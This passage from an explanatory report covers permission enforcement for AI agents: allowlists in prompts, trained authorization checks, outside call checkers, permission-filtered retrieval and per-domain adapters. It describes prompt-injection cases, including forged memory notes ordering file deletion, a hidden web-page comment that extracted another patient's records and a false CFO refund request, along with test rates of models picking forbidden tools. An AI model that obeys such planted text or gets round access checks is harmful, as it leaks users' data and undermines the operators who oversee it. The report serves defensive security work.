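| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The allowlist helped every model, but by very different amounts. Claims of authority worked best against Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without the allowlist and 22% with it. In one case, someone claiming to be the CFO asked an analytics assistant for an urgent $5,000 refund, and without the allowlist Haiku selected the refund tool. Qwen did worst when the task only implied the forbidden action, failing 58% of those tasks with the allowlist and 52% without it. The zeros in the last column are a result of the design rather than the models' behavior, since a model can't select a tool that isn't on its list.

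The test has a serious weakness because Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task, so they couldn't refuse or ask a question. In a second test, the models were free to call nothing, and 100 of the requests needed a tool outside the agent's permissions. With only the prompt rule in place, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of these cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Haiku's 11.5% therefore probably overstates how often it would break the rule in ordinary use. But Haiku also completed only 19.3% of the requests it was allowed to carry out, so the 99% may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools. All three are small models, and newer ones may follow an allowlist more reliably.

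Other tests with free tool choice found lower failure rates. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, planted forged notes in agents' memories telling them to delete files. The system prompt gave the agents read-only access and prohibited deletion. The agents tried to delete files in 1.76% of 7,500 trials across 15 models. This corrected version of the paper withdraws several of the original's headline claims, and Leong warns that such rates depend heavily on the wording of the attack and the system prompt. With a more permissive prompt, the success rate of the same attack on the same hosted models also changed between test periods, so an operator can't assume that a low rate will last.

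A prompt rule can also appear to work better than it does if people check only the model's final answers. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, gave four models tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. Adding six data-handling rules to the prompt cut the share of final answers containing an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still entered the model's input in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1%, and forbidden changes to the records fell only from 8.1% to 5.5%.

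Ana's employer could add "never send salary data outside the company" to its assistant's prompt. That might keep the stranger's email from working, especially with a recent model. But the rule and the email would reach the model in the same sequence of tokens, and the stranger could keep trying new wordings.

### A rule learned in training

Training can make a model more likely to follow a rule without a reminder in every prompt. Li, Liu and colleagues go further and train a model to work out whether the user has permission before it answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, describe a method with three parts:

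1. Software adds permission labels to the model's input. The system prompt gives the labels of the user and the tools, and each retrieved document has its own.
2. Before responding, the model writes out which permissions the request needs, which ones the user has, and whether they match. It then either carries out the request or refuses.
3. During fine-tuning, the model sees requests paired with different user labels. Some users have all the permissions they need, some have only the wrong ones, and some have none. The model learns to help the first group and refuse the others.

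Suppose an analyst asks for a refund. The refund tool requires a payments label, but the analyst has only an analytics label. The model should write that the permissions don't match and then refuse. If *X* is the input, *T* the written check and *Y* the response, the model generates them with probability

*P*(*T*, *Y* | *X*) = *P*(*T* | *X*) · *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*)

The response depends on the check, as intended. But the check is also model output, so it depends on everything in *X*, including any hostile text.

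Li and colleagues tested the method on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On permitted phone operations, accuracy was 94.5% to 96.1%, within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. The gap was larger on general-knowledge questions with 57 subject labels, where accuracy was 3 to 10 points lower. The trained models refused nearly all requests from users without the right permissions.

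Most attempts to get around the models' refusals also failed. In tests using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, attacks succeeded at most 0.27% of the time when the user had the wrong label. The two larger models did equally well when the user had no label. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, failed 6.54% of the time without a label even when there was no attack, and up to 9.12% of the time when there was one. The scoring was crude, since any response without the word "Sorry" counted as a successful attack.

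In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted false statements into the written check, such as a claim that a permitted user lacked permission. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%. They take this as evidence that the check controls the response. The result also suggests that an attacker who could make the model write a false "match" might get a forbidden response, although the reported interventions only pushed the model towards refusal.

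Even if the method works perfectly, it does little to protect Ana. The attacks in these tests came from users who lacked permission, whereas the stranger relies on Ana's permissions. She is allowed to open the salary file and send mail, so the model could correctly write that her permissions match and then forward the file.

### Why a check that is usually right is not enough

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for the parts of a system that its security depends on. Under Christodorescu and colleagues' definition, an attacker must not be able to influence these parts. Their example is the no-execute bit, a marker that stops a processor from running anything stored in a given area of memory. An attacker can put any data there, and the processor still won't run it. A model that decides on refunds doesn't meet this definition, because a customer's message can affect its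 decision.

If a model blocks 99% of hostile requests, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. One email to 300 employees with assistants would be enough for that. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it, so the true risk may be higher, but a model that resists one version of an attack may also resist similar ones. A lower failure rate is still useful because it means fewer incidents and gives the operator more time to notice the attempts. What the operator can't do is list in advance the requests that will get through.

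When the permission check sits outside the model, an operator can examine what the policy permits before deployment. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a test in which two models worked behind the same policy monitor. Attackers succeeded in 2 of 156 attempts with the smaller model and 12 of 156 with the larger one. Every success involved the same task, falsifying content, which the policy allowed. The success rate depended on the model, but the policy determined which attacks could succeed. Harmful actions that the policy permits need other controls.

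### Hiding a tool, allowing a tool and checking a call

Software outside the model can apply the refund rule in three ways. It can hide the refund tool from assistants outside the payments team, allow only the payments team's assistants to call it, or check the values in each call, such as the amount and the account receiving the money. Each stops different attacks, and companies can combine all three.

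Uppala's proxy hides tools by reading the agent's role from a signed token, looking up which areas that role covers, and returning only the matching tools. In a local test, this took about 1.5 milliseconds for a typical request. It also keeps the model's input short. Uppala estimates that naming 500 tools in an allowlist would take about 25,000 tokens per request. A search system can similarly filter documents before the model receives them.

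But a model can try to call a tool that isn't on its list. It may invent a name that happens to match a real tool, or find the name in a hostile email. Millstone and colleagues therefore argue that hiding a tool isn't enough if it still works when called. Uppala's proxy checks the agent's role again when the agent calls a tool. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a company gateway that works out which tools the caller may see, and repeats that step before running any of them.

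The check at call time also protects against servers that offer tools the company hasn't approved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a design in which the company records a fixed list of permitted tools for each server. If the list for a mail server contains only `gmail.search`, the software blocks a call to `gmail.deleteAllMessages`, even if the server advertises that tool and a hostile email has caused the model to call it.

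Permissions that only hide or allow a tool are not enough when the assistant needs that tool for its work. An assistant for the payments team, for example, has to be able to issue refunds. A customer's message could trick it into sending one to an attacker's account. The tool is visible and the caller is on the right team, so the call goes through unless a check on its values, such as the destination account, stops it.

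| Control | An analyst's assistant tries to issue a refund | A payments assistant sends a refund to an attacker | Ana's assistant sends the salary file to the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool | Less likely, but possible if the tool still accepts calls | Goes through | Goes through, because Ana needs to send mail |
| Allow the tool by role | Blocked | Goes through | Goes through |
| Check the values | Blocked if the rule includes the team | Blocked if refunds may go only to approved accounts | Blocked if confidential files may not leave the company |

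### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a *framework*, a library that connects a model to tools and runs the calls the model produces. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether three products, by default, compare the values in a call with a policy before running it. The audit covered the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service.

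None of the three does. All of them let a developer restrict which tools an agent has, and common LangChain paths also check that arguments have the right format. Such a check can confirm that an account number is text, but not that the money should go there. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of allowed actions and works with keys that have limited rights, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. Developers can add their own checks or require human approval, so the audit doesn't show that every product built with these tools is vulnerable. The audit also didn't cover the software on Stripe's servers.

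To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic set up a simulated shop and a fixed model output that tried to replace the shop's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the identical call because the new account wasn't on the shop's approved list. ScopeGate puts each call through these steps:

1. Is the tool covered by the policy?
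2. Are restricted values, such as account numbers, on the approved list?
3. For payments, is the amount a real number between zero and the maximum?
4. If repeating the action could cause harm, does the call come with a key that prevents it from running twice?
5. If any answer is no, or the check produces an error, block the call.

The approved list has to come from a source the model can't change. If the model could add accounts to the list, the attacker's text could make it add one before requesting the payment.

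In the tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and could try again. Mellafe Zuvic notes that these results cover only the attacks tested. The same author wrote the checker and the tests, so an independent team might find weaknesses the tests missed.

### Values the model should not choose

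Sometimes the safest check is not to let the model choose whose data to retrieve. The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant that let patients ask about their own records. The assistant's tool took a patient number from the model and returned that patient's history. The test user was patient 1, but when he asked for another patient's history, the assistant provided it.

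Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the assistant could access only the logged-in patient's records. The same request now failed. But the assistant also read web pages. Quarkslab gave it one about a supposed diabetes study, with a request for patient 2's full history hidden in a comment. The assistant retrieved and printed the history.

The solution was to change the tool. It can compare the requested patient number with the one in the login session and refuse if they differ. Better still, it can take the number from the session, so the model doesn't supply one. The attack failed when Quarkslab repeated it with the original, weaker prompt.

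The same approach works for Ana's mailbox. The runtime knows who has signed in, so `read_mail` doesn't need to let the model choose whose mail to read. But Ana might want to write to anyone, so the model has to fill in the recipient of an email, and software then has to check the recipient against a rule.

Some checks also need current information from a database. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that compares each tool call with the company's records and a log of earlier events. The system allows a call only if a rule permits it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies and every check runs without error. In tests with five models, it stopped 268 calls involving something the customer didn't own, such as another person's order, and 338 calls that would have changed a record without the customer's confirmation. Some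 calls had both faults. A hostile note can claim that the customer has agreed, but the system accepts confirmation only through a separate channel that the model can't write to.

### The cost of stricter checks

Strict checks can stop legitimate work. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, the agents were allowed to read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Many of those tasks required changes that the agents weren't allowed to make. The completion rate stayed the same for the telecoms tasks, which needed no changes. Writing a policy that permits the necessary changes and little else is a separate problem.

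Millstone and colleagues, who work for a company that uses a similar system in production, found a smaller loss. In their main comparison, no protected data entered the model's input and no forbidden change took effect with the outside check in place. The share of tasks completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of those completed without the check had involved a leak or a forbidden change. The share completed safely rose from 22.0% to 58.9%. The policy was supposed to intervene in most of the tasks, so an assistant doing routine work might lose less.

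A good check can even help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short programs that checked a call's arguments against the database raised task success in one benchmark. They stopped agents from making wrong changes that the agents could not have recovered from.

### Flaws in the enforcement software

Checks outside the model are software, so they can have bugs. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a value that computers use for invalid calculations. Comparing this value with the maximum always gives "false", so a program that blocks only amounts above the maximum lets it through. Mellafe Zuvic fixed the problem by accepting only real numbers within the allowed range.

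Leong ran 473 attacks against an outside monitor and found one flaw, which has since been fixed in the monitor's code. In 1,350 further trials, agents tried 83 times to delete a file outside their permitted area and never succeeded. Leong says this work tests whether the checks function as designed, not whether they would withstand an attacker who adapts to them. The systems around a check can also fail. In 116 of Millstone and colleagues' trials, the simulated database mishandled a search after the checker had restricted it, and in 65 cases it returned a wider set of records than it should have. Excluding all 116 trials made little difference to the results.

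Capable agents add to this risk, and Baracaldo's 2026 review notes that even ordinary errors can lead them to get around access controls. An agent that can write and run its own programs may find a weakness in the check that its developers missed. Outside enforcement may therefore not be perfect, but a prompt rule isn't an adequate substitute, since the same agent could ignore it.

Software flaws are also easier to find and fix than a model's mistakes. An engineer can reproduce the "not a number" bug, correct a line of code and add a test to keep it from returning. If a persuasive email steers a model, more training may stop that email but not the next one. A refund checker can be short enough for people to review in full, unlike a large model.

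The check works only if the agent can't bypass it. If the assistant can run commands on a computer that holds the payment service's key, it may be able to issue a refund without using the refund tool. The key should therefore stay with the enforcement software, and the payment service should reject requests from anywhere else. Sankar and colleagues' system also blocks general-purpose commands whose effects it can't predict; these commands made up 13% of the calls it blocked in one set of tests. Prompt rules and training are still useful, because if the model attempts fewer forbidden refunds, fewer can get through any remaining flaw.

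## Permissions on documents and training data

Software can check a refund call against a rule before any money moves because the call contains the amount and the account. But when Ben asks his assistant why staff costs rose, the model calls `search_documents` with a few words that don't show which files will match. The runtime therefore has to check permissions on every file the search finds before the model reads any of the text.

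### How search can respect the reader's rights

Systems that add retrieved documents to a model's input use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in large companies, notes that many such systems start out selecting passages by relevance alone. A system that also checks permissions works roughly as follows:

1. Software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The vectors go into an index, which needs protection of its own because attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from them.
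2. The software copies the document's access list into the index with every passage. Passages from the salary file, for example, carry the list "payroll managers, finance directors".
3. When Ben asks a question, the runtime takes his identity from his sign-in and looks up his groups. The model supplies neither.
4. The search software compares the question's vector with the passages Ben may read, and picks the closest few.
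5. The runtime asks the document store whether Ben may open each of these files now, and drops the passages from any file that the store refuses.
6. The remaining passages enter the model's input.

For each decision, *AGL-1* recommends logging the query, the user or agent, the result, the sources with their version numbers, and a reason for allowing, denying or redacting. An investigator can then tell which text the model had when it wrote a particular answer.

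In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance that puts the check in the same place. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they advise companies to limit each query to the user's permissions at retrieval time, using the role-based or attribute-based system they already run, and to filter the results before the model receives them. If Ben can't open a record in the normal application, his assistant shouldn't be able to either. AWS's *Agentic security*, which announces the guidance, calls for separate agent identities and temporary credentials, as NIST does. It also warns against combining access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders in one component, as Ana's assistant does.

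Filtering by reader protects the salary file if the stranger's email goes to Ben's assistant, but not if it goes to Ana's.

### Ten documents and two readers

Some systems filter after the search or try to remove restricted information from the finished answer. Suppose a company has ten documents, and its search passes the four best matches to the model. Ana and Ben each ask, "Why did staff costs rise this year?" The table lists the documents in order of relevance to that question.

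| Rank | Document | May Ana open it? | May Ben open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Salary file | Yes | No |
| 2 | Monthly payroll totals | Yes | No |
| 3 | Bonus awards | Yes | No |
| 4 | Company staff budget | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Pay policy | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Draft redundancy plan | No | No |
| 7 | Staffing plan | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Sales team budget | No | Yes |
| 9 | Annual report | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Travel policy | Yes | Yes |

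The position of the filter makes no difference to Ana here, but it matters a great deal to Ben:

| Where the filter sits | What the model reads for Ana | What the model reads for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 7, 8 |
| After the search | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| In the answer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

If the software filters by permission after the search, it removes three of Ben's four results because he can't open them, and his answer draws on only one document. The software could retrieve more matches, but it would need the top eight to give him four he can open, and in a collection of a million documents it might need many more. Ben would also learn that the company has restricted files on the subject if he saw a message such as "three results hidden".

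Filtering first avoids both problems but can make the search slower or less accurate. Large indexes usually use shortcuts to find similar vectors instead of comparing every one, and these shortcuts work less well when a filter excludes most of the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that access and privacy controls commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

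Filtering the answer is the weakest choice for Ben's question because the model has already read the salaries. A filter that looks for pay figures would catch "Maria earns $90,000" but could miss "most of the increase went to Maria". The model might also put the figures into a tool call, such as one that sends an email, before there is any answer to filter.

A second model could judge whether an answer suits the reader's role. *ARBITER* (2025) tested this idea by having a language model check both questions and answers against roles. The model was right 85% of the time on a synthetic set of roles and a set of documents, and the paper concludes that the approach isn't yet ready for deployment. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark of invented organisations in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several access rules interacted.

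### Steering the model away from restricted fields

Sometimes the model needs a document that the user is allowed to see only part of. For instance, a hospital accountant may need the bill in a patient's record but not the diagnosis. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents can't separate the two, but the hospital could split the record before indexing it.

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to control what the model does with such text after reading it. They work with *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. First they ran the same questions and documents with and without a statement of the user's permissions and compared the resulting hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation.

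The method learns a small set of such directions and changes the hidden state only along them. If *h* is the hidden state, *R* the matrix that extracts its values along those directions, *T*ₖ the adjustment for permission level *k* and *α* the strength, the new state is

*h*′ = *h* + *α* *R*ᵀ(*T*ₖ(*Rh*) − *Rh*)

The term in brackets is the adjustment, and *R*ᵀ converts it back to the full hidden state. Software outside the model chooses *k*, so a user can't change it by claiming a different role.

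The tests used about 16,000 hospital documents, four roles and four permission levels for each role. Between 0.0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information. At 2.5%, one answer in 40 would leak something that a search filter could have kept out of the model. The method therefore suits documents that mix permitted and restricted fields better than files such as Ana's salary list, which Ben has no reason to read at all.

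### Old lists, shared answers and overshared files

A copied access list can be out of date. Suppose the index copies lists from the document store at 2 a.m. every night, and Ana removes the sales team from a file's list at 10 a.m. The index still lists the sales team for the next 16 hours. The recheck in step 5 catches this error but requires one extra request per file. It can't fix the opposite error, because a file that Ana has just opened to the sales team won't appear in the team's results until the next copy.

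People also change groups. If the index stores the group name "payroll managers" and the runtime looks up the group's members when a user asks a question, someone who leaves the group loses access immediately. If the index stores a list of the members' names instead, that person keeps access until the index next copies permissions from the source, unless the runtime rechecks them there.

Outdated text in the index is harder to catch than outdated permissions. Suppose Ana deletes a salary table from a report and then shares the report with Ben. If the index still contains the table, the runtime can pass it to the model, because the document store correctly confirms that Ben may open the report. To prevent this, the runtime has to compare version numbers as well as check permissions.

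A shared cache can bypass all of these checks. Many systems save answers to common questions to avoid generating them again. If Ana asks for average pay in the sales team and the cache looks up answers only by the question's wording, Ben can ask the same question and receive her answer without any search. The cache should store each answer with its sources and check that Ben has access to all of them before returning it. The same applies to saved memories, particularly when one assistant serves a whole team.

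Even a perfect check gives the wrong result if the permissions are wrong. Suppose a finance manager shared a bonus spreadsheet with the entire company in 2019 so that three colleagues could edit it, then forgot about it. Ben has had permission to open it ever since, but he didn't know it existed. When he asks the assistant about bonuses, it quotes the spreadsheet. The AWS and SANS rule doesn't prevent this, because Ben could have opened the file in the normal application.

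The company has to correct the sharing settings, and can keep company-wide files out of the index until their owners confirm that the whole company should have access. It can also estimate how many of these files are shared too widely by checking a random sample. If the owners of 200 sampled files say that ten should have been private, the true share is probably between 2% and 9%.

### Permitted documents that reveal something restricted

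The four documents that Ben's search returned include the pay policy, the staffing plan and the sales team budget. Suppose the budget gives total pay of $310,000 for the team. The staffing plan lists four sales representatives and a manager, and the pay policy sets every representative's salary at $55,000. The manager therefore earns

310,000 − 4 × 55,000 = $90,000

Ben is allowed to read every number in this calculation, but the company treats the result as confidential. He could have worked it out by hand if he had found the right three documents. The assistant finds them and does the subtraction for him, perhaps in reply to a question that wasn't about the manager.

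*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that checking identity before the search is no longer enough, because models can combine documents in this way. It describes systems that also check individual pieces of information, such as names, before they reach the model. These checks would help if a document contained a name or figure that Ben wasn't allowed to see, but they wouldn't help in this example because he is allowed to see each figure separately. The company could hide pay totals for small teams, but then Ben couldn't use the assistant to manage his own team's budget.

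### Why fine-tuning removes the access list

Retrieval keeps documents separate until someone asks a question, but fine-tuning does not. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, to make the training examples more likely. The salary file and the travel policy may change many of the same weights. Afterwards there are no separate passages to filter, and deleting the salary file from the document store doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

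If Ana's employer fine-tunes a shared model on payroll records, Ben may be able to learn people's salaries just by asking the model. The document store's permissions can't prevent this because the model answers without sending the store a request. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse.

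Several research groups therefore put the restricted knowledge into separate components from the start. The usual component is a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights that software can load or leave out. If *W* is one of the model's original weight matrices, the adapted version is

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

where *B* and *A* are much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, *B* and *A* together have 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. Training changes only *B* and *A*.

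An early test, *AdapterSwap* (2024), assigned web text to access categories by domain and trained adapters on those categories. It measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On restricted text, Llama-2 had a perplexity of 2.4 with the matching adapter available and 15.2 without it. For Mistral, the figures were 1.9 and 28.2.

### Permissioned LLMs

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, developed this idea at Oracle and the University of Cambridge. They define a *security domain* as a set of records that all require the same credentials. Each domain gets its own adapter, and the original model's weights stay fixed. When Ben asks a question, software outside the model authenticates him, looks up his domains and activates only the matching adapters. If *S*ᵤ is the set of domains open to user *u*, and *W*ₛ the weights trained on domain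 *s*, the model answers with its general weights plus

*W*(*u*) = ⋃ *W*ₛ, for every *s* in *S*ᵤ

where ⋃ means all of those sets of weights together. Ben's questions never run through the payroll adapter, so no wording in a prompt can extract what the adapter learned. This protection depends on correct authentication, on correct sorting of the training data, and on the original model not having learned the same records.

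The difficulty is that many people belong to several domains. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to serve them:

- *Activate* runs all of the user's adapters and averages their effects.
- *Merge* combines the trained adapters into a single one.
- *Union* trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of domains.

Tests of these methods measured how much accuracy fell when the right adapter was replaced with one for other domains. A large accuracy gap shows the adapter contains useful knowledge that users without it don't get. The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B when a user has access to two domains.

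| Test data | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous science and hacking) | 27 points | 21 points | 34 points |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 9 points | 5 points | 31 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20 points | 18 points | 59 points |
| RCV1 (text in four domains) | 3 points | 4 points | 24 points |

The gaps for Activate and Merge are small mostly because the adapters interfere with one another and lose knowledge. Averaging failed badly beyond two domains. Merging did better but also got worse as the number of domains grew. Union kept its advantage beyond four domains.

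Union can require a lot of training. Ten domains allow 1,023 combinations, and each domain's data belongs to 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real companies to need far fewer, but they acknowledge that their methods don't scale well beyond a handful of domains or handle deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps. Companies often share files with individual people, and every distinct access list would need its own domain.

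### Attempts to make adapters combine better

Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested whether adapters interfere because they push the same weights in overlapping directions. They separated each adapter's direction from its size before averaging them, which should have helped if overlap were the cause, but the results were almost identical to ordinary averaging. They suspect that the interference arises later, when the model processes the combined information.

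Their main test only weakly supports that conclusion. The merged Llama adapters answered only about 0.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and the Mistral adapters about 1.2%. With so little knowledge in the adapters, even a better merging method might not have shown much improvement.

The two teams also disagree about what counts as a good privacy score. Both test whether an observer can tell, from a model's behavior, which domain's data trained the active adapter. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means the observer can distinguish the domains perfectly. With one active domain, Jayaraman and colleagues scored at least 0.93 on four of their five datasets, and they treat high scores as evidence that the domains are separate. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues scored about 0.61 with merged adapters, and they treat any score above 0.5 as a sign that the adapter reveals something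 about its training data.

Both readings make sense for different questions. A company that separates payroll from sales wants clearly different adapters, but an adapter that reveals which records trained it is a privacy risk for the people in those records. Neither score directly measures whether Ben can get the model to reveal a salary while the payroll adapter is off.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes larger components, called experts, that different organisations train on their own private data and later combine in one model. Each organisation keeps its data, and software can exclude an expert when a user lacks permission. Combining a public expert with the separately trained ones improved performance by an average of 41% over the public expert alone. This approach suits a few organisations with large collections better than a company with thousands of individually shared files.

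*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) points out that separate components also create ongoing work for the operator, who has to withhold some weights from some users, distribute the rest securely and combine adapters while serving requests. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a secret key in the input selects the adapter. The paper reports that this greatly reduced leaks of personal information when the key was missing or wrong, but it leaves for future research attacks that adapt to the key-checking component or try to recover the key.

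When someone leaves payroll, the runtime can immediately stop using the payroll adapter for that person. If Ana restricts a report after training, however, the company has to retrain every adapter trained on it, because those adapters still contain what they learned from the report. With Union, that may mean retraining many combinations.

AWS advises companies to understand where fine-tuning data came from before deciding what to include. Ana's employer could fine-tune its model on material that all staff may read, such as letters that show the company's style. It could leave payroll records in the document store, where a change in permissions takes effect at the next check. The employer should record which documents went into each training run, so that it knows which models to retrain if someone later restricts one of those documents.

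## Least privilege and who sets the limits

Filters on documents and checks on tool calls can only enforce limits that someone has already chosen. The usual rule for choosing them is least privilege, giving the assistant only the permissions its task needs. This is hard for Ana's assistant because each request is a new task, and the mail service offers a fixed list of permissions that may not match any of those tasks. It is also unclear who should set the limits. An administrator doesn't know what Ana will ask for, a model may misread her request, and Ana may click "allow" without looking.

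### Footprints and sufficient grants

A grant's *footprint* is the set of all operations it allows, including those the task doesn't need. If *M*(*s*) is the set of operations that permission *s* allows, the footprint of a grant *G* is

*F*(*G*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), for every *s* in *G*

A grant is *sufficient* if its footprint covers the task. With *T* as the set of operations the task needs, this means

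*T* ⊆ *F*(*G*)

Suppose again that Ana wants the assistant to go through this morning's mail and send Ben the travel policy. Any operation in *F*(*G*) but not in *T* is excess. It doesn't help Ana with this task, but an attacker who steers the assistant can use it.

| Grant | Sufficient? | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | No, because the assistant can't open the policy or send it | Mail from other days |
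| Everything Ana can do | Yes | The salary file, deleting mail, sending anything to anyone |
| Read mail, open the company-policy folder, send mail | Yes | Older mail, other policies, sending to anyone |
| Read this morning's mail, open the travel policy, send it once to Ben | Yes | Almost none |

The third grant, from the intersection example, still lets the assistant send the stranger a summary of Ana's inbox. The fourth prevents that. A mail service is unlikely to offer a permission for sending one file to Ben, so software outside the model would have to apply the narrower limits to each call.

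An assistant's tools are only one possible source of excess privilege. Surapani and colleagues also consider whether the current step needs the tool, which values the call may contain, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. An assistant with exactly the right tools could still get too much data, for example if `read_mail` returned Ana's whole mailbox when she had asked about one morning's mail.

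### A new request needs a new grant

A phone app usually has a fixed purpose, so its developer can choose permissions in advance and a reviewer can compare them with the app's code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer or fixed program, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment saying that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue.

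| Operation | "Comment on issue 745 that we're done" | "Summarize issue 745" |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Needed | Needed |
| Post a comment on it | Needed | Not needed |
| Use anything else in GitLab or the browser session | Not needed | Not needed, unless the summary requires a linked issue |

If the agent keeps the first grant, it can still post comments while it writes the summary. Someone could plant text in the issue telling the agent to post private information there. A grant that covered only the issue page would prevent this but might be too narrow, because the agent may also have to read another issue that this one depends on.

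When the second request arrives, the model's input may already contain text from issue 745, some of it written by strangers. If a model uses the whole conversation to work out the new permissions, that text can influence the result. The operator could clear the conversation first, which Christodorescu and colleagues consider secure but less useful. The agent would lose the record of its earlier work, so it could not interpret a request such as "do the same for the next issue". They suggest writing policies in a language precise enough for software to work out how each change affects the agent's total permissions.

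### Tasks with no single smallest grant

Least privilege seems to assume that each task has a single smallest set of permissions sufficient to complete it. Xu (2026) tested this assumption in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, using Microsoft's and Google's tables of what each permission allows. The Microsoft table covers Graph, an interface that programs use to reach mail, files, Teams messages and other company data.

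Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if its footprint fits inside the other's. A sufficient grant is *minimal* if no other sufficient grant is smaller. A task can have several minimal grants, each allowing something the others don't.

| Tasks | Number tested | Share with no single smallest grant |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, program acting as itself | 450 | 30.7% |
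| Graph, acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, operations on one type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |

The personal-account figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 tasks. Xu also generated all the tasks by grouping related operations from the vendors' tables, without observing real agents. The percentages therefore describe how the vendors divide up their permissions, and an office assistant may face this problem more or less often.

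One of the Google tasks is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. Two permissions are minimal and sufficient:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

Each permission allows some operations that the other does not. An attacker steering an agent could use the first to alter data in BigQuery, or the second to reach many more services. A company worried about sabotage might choose the second, and one worried about leaks might choose the first. The 61 changes under a "read-only" permission look odd, but some may not change anything, because Xu counts changes mainly by the type of web request.

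A simple risk score can hide how much two minimal options differ. Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4. For the task of listing and creating OAuth permission grants, one minimal option reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that each offer some operation) and another reaches 11, but both are rated 4. In the two larger groups of Graph tasks, 67.4% and 74.4% of such competing pairs had equal ratings. Microsoft also marks its own least-privilege recommendation for each operation, which Xu did not evaluate. An administrator who follows that recommendation might not notice that it involves a choice between different risks.

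Vendors could solve part of the problem by adding permissions. The typical conflict, found in 41.3% to 66.9% of the competing pairs, is between a broad permission over a small area and a narrow one over a large area. A new permission that allowed only what both allow would grant less than either.

Xu also gave six leading models Graph tasks, each with a list of minimal and larger grants, and told them to choose the option that gave the least additional authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. A benchmark that only checks whether the grant is minimal would miss most of these poor choices.

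In a related test where every option was minimal, the models chose the grant that allowed the fewest operations 54.6% of the time when they saw only the permissions' names, and 79.9% of the time when they also saw how many operations each grant allowed. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

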